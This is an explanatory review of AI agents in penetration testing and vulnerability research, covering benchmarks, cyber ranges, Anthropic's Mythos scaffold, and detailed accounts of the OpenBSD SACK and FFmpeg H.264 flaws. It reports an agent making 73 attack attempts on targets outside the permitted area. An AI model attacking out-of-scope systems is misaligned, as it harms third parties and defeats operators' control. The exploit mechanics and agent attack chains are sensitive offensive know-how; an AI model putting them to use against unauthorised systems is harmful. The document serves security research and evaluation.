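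Wiz also tried an agent on a real incident. An intruder had entered a customer's server, which showed visitors only a blank error page. Investigators gave the agent three folders that an earlier search had found, and it spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on elaborate attacks against them. A human investigator searched again with a much longer list of folder names and within about five minutes found the way in, an administration page with a default password. The agent missed this well-known kind of weakness because it kept to the folders it had been given.

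### AgentCyberRange

The Wiz and Irregular websites each had one intended flaw and a clear end point. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) describes a harder and more realistic test, built by researchers at Fudan University in China. One half has 15 real web applications, including the publishing system WordPress, with 110 vulnerabilities in total. Of these, 56 were public, 18 were unpublished (the researchers had first reported them to the developers), and the researchers planted the other 36. The other half has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts, of which 43 lie on a route of attack and the rest are decoys.

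The agents worked with three levels of help. At the lowest level, they received only an application's address or a network's entry point. At the middle level, they also learned which pages were vulnerable or how the network was laid out. At the highest, they learned the type of flaw or other specific details. An oracle checked the results. For an SQL injection, for example, the agent had to read a random string from the database through the page that the reference list gave for that flaw.

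With the least help, the best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, found an average of 16.1% of the 110 web vulnerabilities per run. It found 31 of them, or 28.2%, in at least one of three runs. In the company networks, it completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks. With the most detailed hints, its averages rose to 33.0% of the vulnerabilities and 46.3% of the tasks. The weakest system, Kimi 2.6 in its own coding agent, found 3.0% of the vulnerabilities and completed 5.7% of the tasks without hints.

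Most failures on the web applications happened because the agents stayed on the obvious pages and never reached the vulnerable one. Liu and colleagues counted the interactions needed to get from the starting address to each vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away and 11% of those six away. Ordinary web scanners have also long had trouble reaching pages far from the starting address.

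Agents with quite similar abilities can get very different scores, depending largely on what counts as success. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a success rate of up to 84.62% that XBOW, a company selling a penetration-testing agent, reported on its own benchmark. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports a best result of 69.3% from a trial of 19 models on 300 controlled servers. Conde and colleagues took a single XBOW challenge, which an agent would normally pass by retrieving one flag, and had experts list every vulnerability in it. The experts listed 20. That challenge and two practice applications had 108 known flaws in total, and none of the agents tested found them all in one run.

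### The flaw in ComfyUI

During the AgentCyberRange trials, GPT-5.5 in Codex reported a vulnerability that was not on the benchmark's list. It found that in ComfyUI, a widely used program for running AI-generation workflows, a workflow supplied by an attacker could write files outside its output folder. This might let the attacker tamper with the program's own files and gain control of it. Liu and colleagues checked the finding by hand, ruled out duplicates and concluded that it was a zero-day.

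This is essentially the same mistake as the one in the upload form from the first section, so it was a new instance of a known class. The agent found the flaw without being told it existed, by testing a running application much as a penetration tester would. The case shows that standard testing can find zero-days, even in a popular program.

The benchmark's automatic scoring gave no credit for the discovery because it accepted only flaws on the reference list. Conde and colleagues had warned that such lists can make real findings look like errors. Liu and colleagues report that the agents also found other valid flaws outside the list, some of them already public. The published scores therefore understate what the agents found, though a person had to check each extra report before anyone could rely on it.

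### Is this checklist testing?

The agents' searches can fairly be called "checklist-style". Testing guides routinely cover default passwords, open folders, outdated programs and SQL injection, and the ComfyUI flaw would fit a category OWASP has used for years. The same is true of the professionals' searches in the ARTEMIS study. Only one of their 69 valid findings, a password in a public shared folder, scored above 4 for difficulty of detection.

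The description fits the agents' method less well because an agent chooses many of its steps based on what it has just seen. In one AgentCyberRange run, GPT-5.5 tried to attack a messaging service with Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made exploits, and failed. In another run against the same service, it wrote its own exploit and took over the host. When antivirus software deleted a program that an agent had left on a server, the agent could alter the program and regain access.

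GPT-5.5 also linked weaknesses into a longer attack. In one simulated network, it entered through a reporting tool and gained full control of the tool's host through a database service. The database contained an administrator's password for a website deeper in the network. The agent logged in to the website, found a way to upload a program, took over that host, and used it to reach a third part of the network. It then failed to obtain the last password it needed. Each weakness was of a familiar type, but no checklist could have set out the sequence in advance, because each step depended on what the agent had found in the previous one.

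### Covering ground and choosing a direction

Agents do best on tests that reward trying many familiar techniques in many places. The clearest recent evidence is an experiment in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). Forty people, half of them helped by an AI agent, spent eight hours testing identical simulated networks. The researchers also ran the agent alone, using Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It made 22 valid findings, while the people without AI averaged 5.6.

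However, all the agent's findings were on the outer part of the network. It never gained control of an internal host, although 13 of the 20 people working with the same agent had findings in the internal part. Only three of the 20 people without AI did, but one of them got the highest score in the experiment. People without AI also found one critical and ten high-severity weaknesses that nobody in the AI-assisted group reported. The agent's result comes from a single run, on a model that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused to continue authorised testing. A stronger model might have got further.

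Agents with wide coverage can still miss flaws, and their findings can vary between runs. GPT-5.5 found only 17 of the AgentCyberRange web flaws in more than one of its three runs. Conde and colleagues found that combining three runs of Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of known flaws it discovered. For another system, repeated runs mainly added false positives.

Many agents have struggled most with using a partial success to get further. One AgentCyberRange network contained a company wiki. A tester was supposed to break into the wiki, find a password there, use it to read another application's source code, and discover a new flaw in that code. None of the six systems completed all these steps. The agents could break into the wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for penetration testing, failed in the same way. Agents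 also wasted many steps on decoys, whereas an experienced tester would have judged which hosts were likely to be useful.

Researchers disagree about why agents stall. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. This suggests that poor memory is the cause. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by giving two versions of PentestGPT a record of what they had already explored, but neither did better. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the agent still had the evidence for a way forward but never formed a plan to use it.

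The experiment had only three practice targets, and the stalled runs came from the older version, which used the open model Kimi K2.5. A newer version with Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three, but the model may have seen the public solutions in training. A review of 111 studies must also include many older systems, so both explanations may be right for different agents. Still, better record-keeping alone seems unlikely to solve the problem if the agent doesn't recognise which record matters.

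Testers also need to stay within the permitted targets. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent made 73 attempts on targets outside the permitted area. The 20 people using AI made 505 such attempts, most of them by four people, while those working without AI made eight. This may be one reason firms keep people in charge. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the industry body CREST found 81% of firms offering threat-led penetration testing, which imitates realistic attackers, use AI beyond experiments, but with limited autonomy.

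The strongest models of 2026 have become much better at long attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily with more computing power and showed no sign of levelling off. In later AISI tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The networks had no active defenders, and their builders had laid out a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to follow.

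In another project, a frontier model worked out a five-step attack without being given the steps. The attack exploited a configuration mistake and let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI judged that a routine review would probably have missed this route.

AISI's newest range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, has no planted chain of weaknesses, and its builders hardened it as a careful owner would. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models still compromised it without human help, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) names them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Breaking in need not involve a new kind of flaw, because a hardened network can still contain ordinary mistakes that its builders overlooked. But with no prepared route, the models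 had to choose which leads to pursue and how to combine them, which is where the agents of 2025 had most often failed.

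## How does an agent find an unknown flaw in source code?

A vulnerability researcher who has the source code can read every line, run a private copy and crash it as often as necessary, whereas a penetration tester usually sees a system only from outside. Open-source software gives AI agents the same advantages. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic describe using the model with a surprisingly simple scaffold to search such software for zero-days. They moved to unknown flaws partly because a model may remember the answer to a known one.

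### From a folder of code to a bug report

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code and has no internet connection. The agent can't search online for hints, and a test that goes wrong does no damage outside the container.

The model first rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that processes raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. The search starts with the highest-rated files and works down.

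Each agent then receives a different file to focus on, because otherwise hundreds of copies of the model might all report the same obvious bug. The instructions are one paragraph long and amount to a request to find a security vulnerability of any kind in the program.

The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw. For example, it might notice that a function copies a name from a file into a fixed-size space in memory, and suspect that nothing limits the name's length. It can test this by creating a file that contains a very long name and running the program on it. If nothing goes wrong, it can add lines that print the program's internal values, or step through the program with a debugger, and then revise its hypothesis. At the end of a run, the agent either concludes that there is no bug or writes a report that includes a demonstration of the bug and the steps to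 reproduce it.

An agent can reliably confirm memory flaws with AddressSanitizer (ASan), one of the sanitizers described earlier. ASan catches bad memory reads and writes even when the program would otherwise have kept running. Anthropic used this kind of check with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all 112 bugs it sent to the makers of Firefox were real. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because they are easy to verify.

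Finally, another copy of the model receives the finished report and is asked to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This step filters out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. Human experts then check the most serious reports before anyone contacts the software's maintainers.

The experts' verdicts give some idea of how well the filter works. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. Results were weaker in a larger sample described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated as high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The larger sample probably includes flaws that no crash can confirm.

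Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, has made the review stricter, according to Sysdesign-wiki's summary, *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026). Its reviewing agent uses a different model from the one that found the bug, and it cannot report bugs of its own, so it only looks for faults in the report. Cloudflare also asks separately whether the code is wrong and whether an attacker can reach it, because the model answers each question better alone.

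### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

The scaffold's best-known discovery was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use, with an unusually strong reputation for security. The flaw is in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to make sure data arrives complete.

TCP numbers the bytes a computer sends, and the receiver acknowledges the ones it receives. Suppose bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 arrive, but 11 to 14 get lost. Under the original rules, the receiver could acknowledge only the bytes up to 10, so the sender might resend everything after that. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension from 1996, lets the receiver add that it has 15 to 20. OpenBSD adopted SACK in 1998.

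The sender keeps a list of the holes, the ranges of bytes that the receiver is still missing. In the example, the list has one entry, for bytes 11 to 14. When another selective acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the new range fills. If the new range also reveals a gap beyond everything acknowledged so far, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list.

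The code contained two mistakes. The first was that it checked whether the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. On its own, this is usually harmless, because a receiver that claims to have bytes −5 to 10 achieves nothing more than one that claims 1 to 10.

The other mistake was in the step that adds a hole. Each entry in the list stores the memory address of the next one, so the kernel adds a hole by writing the new hole's address into the last entry. If the same acknowledgement has just deleted the only entry, the kernel is left with a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, and crashes when it tries to write there.

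This looked impossible. To delete the only hole, an acknowledgement has to start at or before the hole's first byte, which is 11 in the example. To add a new hole, it also has to start after the highest byte already acknowledged, which is 20. No ordinary number meets both conditions.

TCP's numbers are not quite ordinary, however. They have 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion bytes the count returns to zero, and a byte with a small number may come after one with a large number. To decide whether byte *a* comes before byte *b*, OpenBSD calculated

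(int)(a − b) < 0

which means that it subtracted *b* from *a*, read the result as a signed 32-bit number, and checked whether it was negative. This is equivalent to arranging the numbers in a circle and going the shorter way round. It gives the right answer as long as the two numbers are less than half the circle apart, as they always are in honest traffic.

A circle of only 16 numbers, from 0 to 15, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the hole starts at 2, the highest acknowledged byte is 5, and an acknowledgement arrives that starts at 11. Going from 2 to 11 takes nine steps forwards but only seven backwards, so 11 counts as coming before 2. Going from 5 to 11 takes six steps forwards but ten backwards, so 11 counts as coming after 5. It therefore meets both conditions.

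On the real circle, an attacker needs a starting number about 2.1 billion away from the genuine data. The kernel never checked the start, so it accepted such a number, deleted the only hole, tried to add another and crashed. The attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

The patch OpenBSD (2026) published on 25 March corrects both mistakes. The kernel now ignores a range that starts before the first unacknowledged byte, and it checks for a null pointer before adding a hole. At this point in the old code, OpenBSD's programmers had commented that the last hole was "not NULL".

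Human experts had looked closely at these lines before. *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (Plevinsky and Vainshtein, 2019) described a different flaw in the same function. An attacker could make the list of holes grow to about 32,000 entries, so that the kernel spent more and more time searching it. OpenBSD responded by limiting the list to 128 holes. Check Point Research, which employed Plevinsky and Vainshtein, published a technical record with the finding that reproduces the faulty step and its comment. The two were investigating how SACK software behaved under load, after researchers at Netflix had found related problems in Linux and FreeBSD, and the null pointer was unrelated to load.

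A missing limit, an integer overflow and a null pointer are all well-known classes of error. The difficulty lay in combining them. A tester who found that the kernel accepted an implausible start would have seen no effect and might well have moved on. To recognize the attack, the tester would also have had to notice what the later code assumes.

The flaw was less serious than its fame might suggest, because it lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the developers classed the three-line patch as a reliability fix, and thinks that probably nobody ever exploited the flaw. Plura still calls the bug impressive, because to find it a fuzzer would have had to produce a range starting about two billion away from the real gap.

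### The 65,536th slice

FFmpeg, a library for reading and writing audio and video, had received even more automated testing than OpenBSD. Google (2014) described more than two years of continuous fuzzing, first on 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. Google said it had helped fix over 1,000 bugs in FFmpeg (The Next Web, 2014). Throughout that time, FFmpeg contained a vulnerability that Mythos Preview found twelve years later.

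The flaw is in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table of every block's slice number.

Each entry in the table has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding a frame, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, a sentinel value meaning that the position doesn't belong to any slice yet. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Normal video has only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near the sentinel.

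If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block of that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the neighbouring position, finds 65,535 and treats that position as part of the same slice, even though there is no block there. FFmpeg then writes outside the memory set aside for the picture and crashes.

The misleading sentinel dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code. The vulnerability is not critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for the patches. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

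Those five million runs show the limits of using code coverage as feedback. Every ordinary video reaches the line that compares slice numbers. A frame with 100 slices runs the same code as a frame with ten, so coverage feedback rarely leads the fuzzer to keep the larger one and build on it. A well-formed frame with 65,536 slices also needs at least 65,536 blocks, or about 16.8 million pixels, twice as many as a 4K television picture. Random changes to a small sample video are very unlikely to produce such a frame.

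ASan would have caught the bad write immediately, but nothing guided the fuzzers to the input that triggers it. A reader of the source code can see that the table and the counter have different sizes, ask what happens when the count reaches 65,535, and build a frame to find out.

### What a thousand runs cost

Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $50 is not what it would cost to find such a flaw.

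Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. As with a fuzzer's random inputs, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and a price of $20 per run, the results are as follows.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 0.1% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 500 | $10,000 | 39% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
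| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |

Finding this flaw would take a thousand runs on average, so the expected cost is $20,000, about 400 times the price of the lucky run. Even after a thousand runs, there is a 37% chance of not having found it.

The value of *p* is also very uncertain. If exactly one run in a thousand succeeded, the 95% confidence interval stretches from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Repeating the search from the beginning might therefore cost anywhere from $3,600 to $800,000 on average.

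The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the runs were not identical. An agent that started from a file about printer settings had almost no chance of finding the SACK flaw, but one that started from the TCP code may have had a good chance. Much of the $20,000 therefore went to searching the rest of the operating system, which produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, each cost roughly $500. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found a number of flaws. Neither total includes the cost of the human experts who checked the reports.

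Repeated runs are useful only if there is a way to identify the successful ones. When ASan checks the results, a failed run wastes about $20. If there were no automatic check, a thousand runs could produce a thousand plausible reports, and a person would need about half a working year to read them at an hour each.

Each try by a fuzzer costs far less than an agent's run. At 10,000 tries a second and five cents an hour for a processor core, $20 buys about 14 billion tries. A fuzzer is therefore better value for finding flaws that random inputs trigger easily. An agent is worth its price when reading the code makes each try billions of times more likely to succeed, as it probably did with the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws.

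### Models and fuzzers together

The two methods suit different flaws, so it makes sense to combine them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested this on a large scale. The scored round of the final took place on 26 June 2025, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, and DARPA announced the results in August. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones, in copies of real C and Java projects. Each of the seven teams could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Their systems had no internet access except to the approved models and the resources needed to build the software.

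To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it through a harness, a small program that passes test data to one part of a project. *SoK* describes two ways that five of the seven teams used models. The first was to help the fuzzer. A model read the harness, worked out what kind of data it took, and wrote a short Python script to generate good starting inputs. When the fuzzer could not get past a check in the code, the model could write an input that would.

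The other way was closer to Anthropic's scaffold. The model looked for suspicious code and tried to write an input that would make it fail. If the input didn't work, the system passed it to the fuzzer, since a small change might be enough. Some systems also gave the model inputs from the fuzzer that had reached the suspicious code without triggering a flaw.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found only 37%. (DARPA's first announcement gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some reports have lower percentages.)

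To estimate how much of this was due to the models, *SoK* later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws. The fuzzer found 34. The competing systems found 22 that it missed, and neither found the other seven. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect data with a strict structure, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF file, and random changes usually break that structure. In other cases, the harmful part of the input had to be compressed or written in a particular encoding to reach the flaw. The models could work out such requirements from the code.

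That comparison favours each side in one way. The researchers ran their fuzzer on the right harness with 16 cores for up to six hours, while the competing systems had to divide their resources among many harnesses. But 15 of the 22 extra flaws came from tasks in which the systems received a recent code change as a possible location of the flaw. In most of these tasks, this narrowed the search from a whole project to a few hundred lines.

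The final ranking depended heavily on reliability. Two strong systems stopped working partway through, and the winner, Atlantis, gained most of its lead after that. The researchers calculate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running. The score is therefore a poor measure of which team's models were best at finding flaws.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is easy to misread in the same way as the $50 run. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that it is an average over every kind of success, including patches, assessments of other tools' reports, and flaws that several teams found separately. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws that DARPA counted gives about $5,000 per flaw, though that money also paid for the patches.

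The 18 real flaws were the zero-days mentioned earlier, which the organisers had not planted. *SoK* later raised the count to 25, with at least one from every team. One team relied on language models for everything beyond basic fuzzing. Its system found 28 vulnerabilities, including six zero-days, according to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025). After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to use their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

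### One workflow on five kinds of target

Anthropic's scaffold and the contest both had source code, and both relied mainly on crashes as proof. A group at Arizona State University has tried agents on a wider range of software, using general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Bajaj and colleagues divide the work into five phases:

1. Learn how the target is built and where data enters it.
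2. Choose the parts and the classes of flaw that deserve attention.
3. Form hypotheses about particular flaws.
4. Test each hypothesis, then discard it or refine it.
5. Report the confirmed flaws, find their causes and help to repair them.

The phases stayed the same for every target, but the tests in the fourth phase varied, and so did the reliability of the results.

For the Linux kernel, the agents worked with a fuzzer, as they did for the flaw involving combined network connections described earlier. The group found about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVE numbers so far.

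For XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, the group paired each component with each class of memory flaw and assigned agents to the combinations. One agent found an error in a function that receives several network messages at once. According to a comment in the code, the function should reuse an existing storage area if it is large enough, but the programmer reversed the comparison, so the function reused areas that were too small. The mistake was in Apple's desktop system from September 2023 until March 2026. It is obvious to anyone who compares the comment with the line below it, but a fuzzer cannot read comments and would have needed a harness that varied the sizes of both the messages and the storage area.

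Another XNU flaw, more than ten years old, appeared only after a long exchange with another computer. Existing network software follows the protocol too strictly to trigger it, so the agent wrote its own program to act as the other computer.

Windows drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, usually come without source code. The researchers used a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like source code, although the original names are lost. The agents made fewer false guesses after a model had given the functions and variables meaningful names. They also produced better hypotheses when they worked out the driver's purpose and what might go wrong with it before reading the details. Otherwise, they tended to focus too much on patterns common in all decompiled code.

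Arbitrary drivers are difficult to run in a test environment, so the group checked the agents' hypotheses with symbolic execution, covering up to three layers of function calls. This ruled out many of them, for instance because another function already checked the size of the data. Most of the agents' hypotheses about drivers were false, and people still had to sort through those that remained.

With firmware, the software built into devices, the agents first identified a device's open-source components and checked whether known flaws in them were still there, much like checklist testing. They then looked for unknown flaws in the same source code and checked whether the device used the faulty part. One agent reported that a device encrypted its Bluetooth traffic with blank keys. A researcher insisted on a test, and the captured traffic was not encrypted at all, because the device never ran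 that code. The agent withdrew its report. For tests like this, it had to ask people to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and to operate the equipment.

The web applications produced the most misleading confirmations. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 applications and demonstrated each one on a local copy. A second round of agents discarded about half, and the researchers still found many false positives among the rest. Some of the attacks worked only in the test environment. In another case, an agent showed that one user could reach another's data, but the application was meant to let both users see it.

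Bajaj and colleagues also tried a much narrower search. Their group had used agents to rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They then gave other agents details of bugs that people had found in the original libraries and asked them to look for the same mistakes in the new versions. A single pass found several such bugs per library on average, even though the agents that wrote the new code had instructions to avoid them.

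## How much depends on being told where to look?

The agents that searched the rewritten Rust libraries had a large advantage, because people had told them which mistakes to look for. A hint like this can greatly narrow a search. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The median codebase had 613,227 lines, and the median repair changed seven. An agent that knows which lines are wrong only has to work out how to trigger the mistake. Without a hint, it first has to find those lines, which is the part of the job that counts as discovery.

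### GPT-4 with and without a description

In an early experiment, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent with and without public descriptions of the flaws it had to exploit (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The 15 flaws were N-days, meaning they were already publicly disclosed, in open-source software, and most were in web applications. The agent had a browser, a terminal and web search, and ran on a scaffold of only 91 lines. With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five tries. Without them, it exploited one (7%). The nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions.

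The 87% success rate makes GPT-4 look more dependable than it was, since a single try succeeded only 40% of the time. The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without descriptions, it identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. At the success rate it had with descriptions, it would have exploited about four. However, 15 flaws are too few for exact conclusions.

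Fang and colleagues noticed that without a description, the agent usually stuck to one kind of attack. For example, it might try one form of SQL injection after another and never test for anything else. Although the task was much harder, the agent took slightly fewer steps on average, 21 instead of 24. Fang and colleagues suspected that the agent was running out of room for text in the model's working memory.

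### Starting from a bug that somebody has fixed

Later in 2024, Google had its agent Big Sleep, which ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, start from recently fixed bugs and look for variants of them. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search for any flaw. A recent fix gives the agent a definite theory to test, which is that a similar bug probably exists somewhere else. Variants were also a practical target because attackers kept exploiting ones that fuzzing had missed.

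The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, the agent received the programmer's note and the altered lines and looked for related problems in the current code.

It found one in a function that works with column numbers. SQLite uses −1 as a special value for a row's own identifier, much as FFmpeg used 65,535 to mean "no slice". The function treated −1 as an ordinary column number, so it could write to memory just before the space set aside for it. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the flawed code reached an official release.

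The hint was weaker than it sounds, because the change that started the successful run was only loosely related to the flaw. The agent reached the faulty function while testing a vaguer idea about the same part of the program. But people had also helped by giving the agent a build that included the programmers' own checks, and one of these stopped the program as soon as the number was out of range.

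The team then searched for the flaw with a fuzzer for 150 processor-hours and did not find it. They still thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

By 2026, the strongest agents no longer needed a known bug to start from. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw after a one-paragraph request that didn't mention a specific bug or type of bug. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to follow. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days but failed most of the medium and hard tasks.

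Hints still help current models, some much more than others. In the AgentCyberRange trials, Liu and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.5 which pages of the web applications were vulnerable doubled its average and accounted for almost all of its improvement. Adding the type of flaw and other details raised the average by less than one percentage point. In the simulated company networks, by contrast, a map of the network made no difference on average to the share of tasks that the six systems completed in at least one of three runs, while details of the individual weaknesses added 13 percentage points.

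### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used test of this kind, systematically varies the hints given to the agent. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all originally found by Google's continuous fuzzing service. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. An automatic check runs that input on the program before and after the developers' fix, and the agent passes if only the older version crashes.

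| Level | What the agent receives | What the task resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the repair | Open-ended discovery |
| 1 | The same code and a short description of the flaw | Reproducing a public report |
| 2 | All of the above and the record of a crash, with function names and line numbers | Reproducing a detailed report |
| 3 | All of the above, the patch and the repaired code | Attacking systems whose owners have not installed the patch |

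The median description at level 1 is 24 words long and usually gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. With this description, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 3.5% at level 0 to about 9%. However, the level 0 score understates how often agents find vulnerabilities, because if an agent finds a different flaw that the repair did not fix, its test input will crash both the original and repaired versions, and the attempt will count as a failure.

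Most published scores are from level 1, and they have risen quickly. In 2025, the best combinations of model and scaffold passed about 20% of the tasks. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an August 2026 post by the security company depthfirst, Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. depthfirst argues that the industry should stop using level 1 as its main measure, because an agent that starts with a description of the vulnerability isn't discovering anything.

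Scores this close to the maximum are also hard to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, gives this as one reason why some people thought GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) concluded that in 22.4% of the tasks, the description, the patch and the two versions of the program do not all fit the same flaw.

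Ding and Wu also examined a complete level 1 run by the model GLM-5.3, which scored 85.3%. In 89 of its 1,286 successes, the input seemed to trigger a different flaw from the one described. In one task, the agent was supposed to demonstrate a mistake in how HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on the screen, reads one kind of font table. Its input instead triggered a mistake in the code for another font format, and it passed because the newer version of HarfBuzz happened to fix both. If only the intended flaws count, the score falls to 78.8%. Language models made most of these judgements, so the exact figure is uncertain.

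A high score at level 1 is weak evidence of how an agent would do without the description. CyberGym-E2E, from the same Berkeley group, tests agents on the whole process of finding a flaw, demonstrating it and repairing it. Shi and colleagues report that agents can often write a good patch but still have difficulty finding and demonstrating the flaw.

### Thirty-four zero-days, found in two ways

Wang and colleagues also confirmed 34 zero-days while developing CyberGym. Nine turned up in the ordinary tests, where agents were trying to reproduce known flaws. In those tests, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the repaired version of the program, and 35 of those also crashed the latest version. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates by hand, which left the nine unreported flaws. These had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. As with the ComfyUI flaw, the benchmark gave no credit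 for finding them.

The other 25 zero-days came from an open-ended search. Wang and colleagues gave agents the latest source code of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and asked for inputs that would cause a crash. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same zero-days.

The 25 new flaws are the better evidence of discovery, because nobody had told the agents what was wrong or where. Finding one for every 17 projects is a better result than it may seem, because Google's fuzzing service supports all of these projects and neither model had passed more than 22% of the tasks at level 1.

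### One function from FreeBSD

A public dispute about hints began in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system. The server copies a credential from a network message into a partly filled 128-byte space in memory without checking that the credential will fit.

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported a test of eight small or inexpensive models in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort cut the faulty function out of its file, gave it to each model, explained that the credential's length came from the network, and asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the overflow, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens,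 the units in which companies charge for a model's text.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even though Fort's prompt suggested thinking about what happens when TCP's numbers wrap around to zero. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model, explained the whole attack. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B concluded that the code was "robust to such scenarios".

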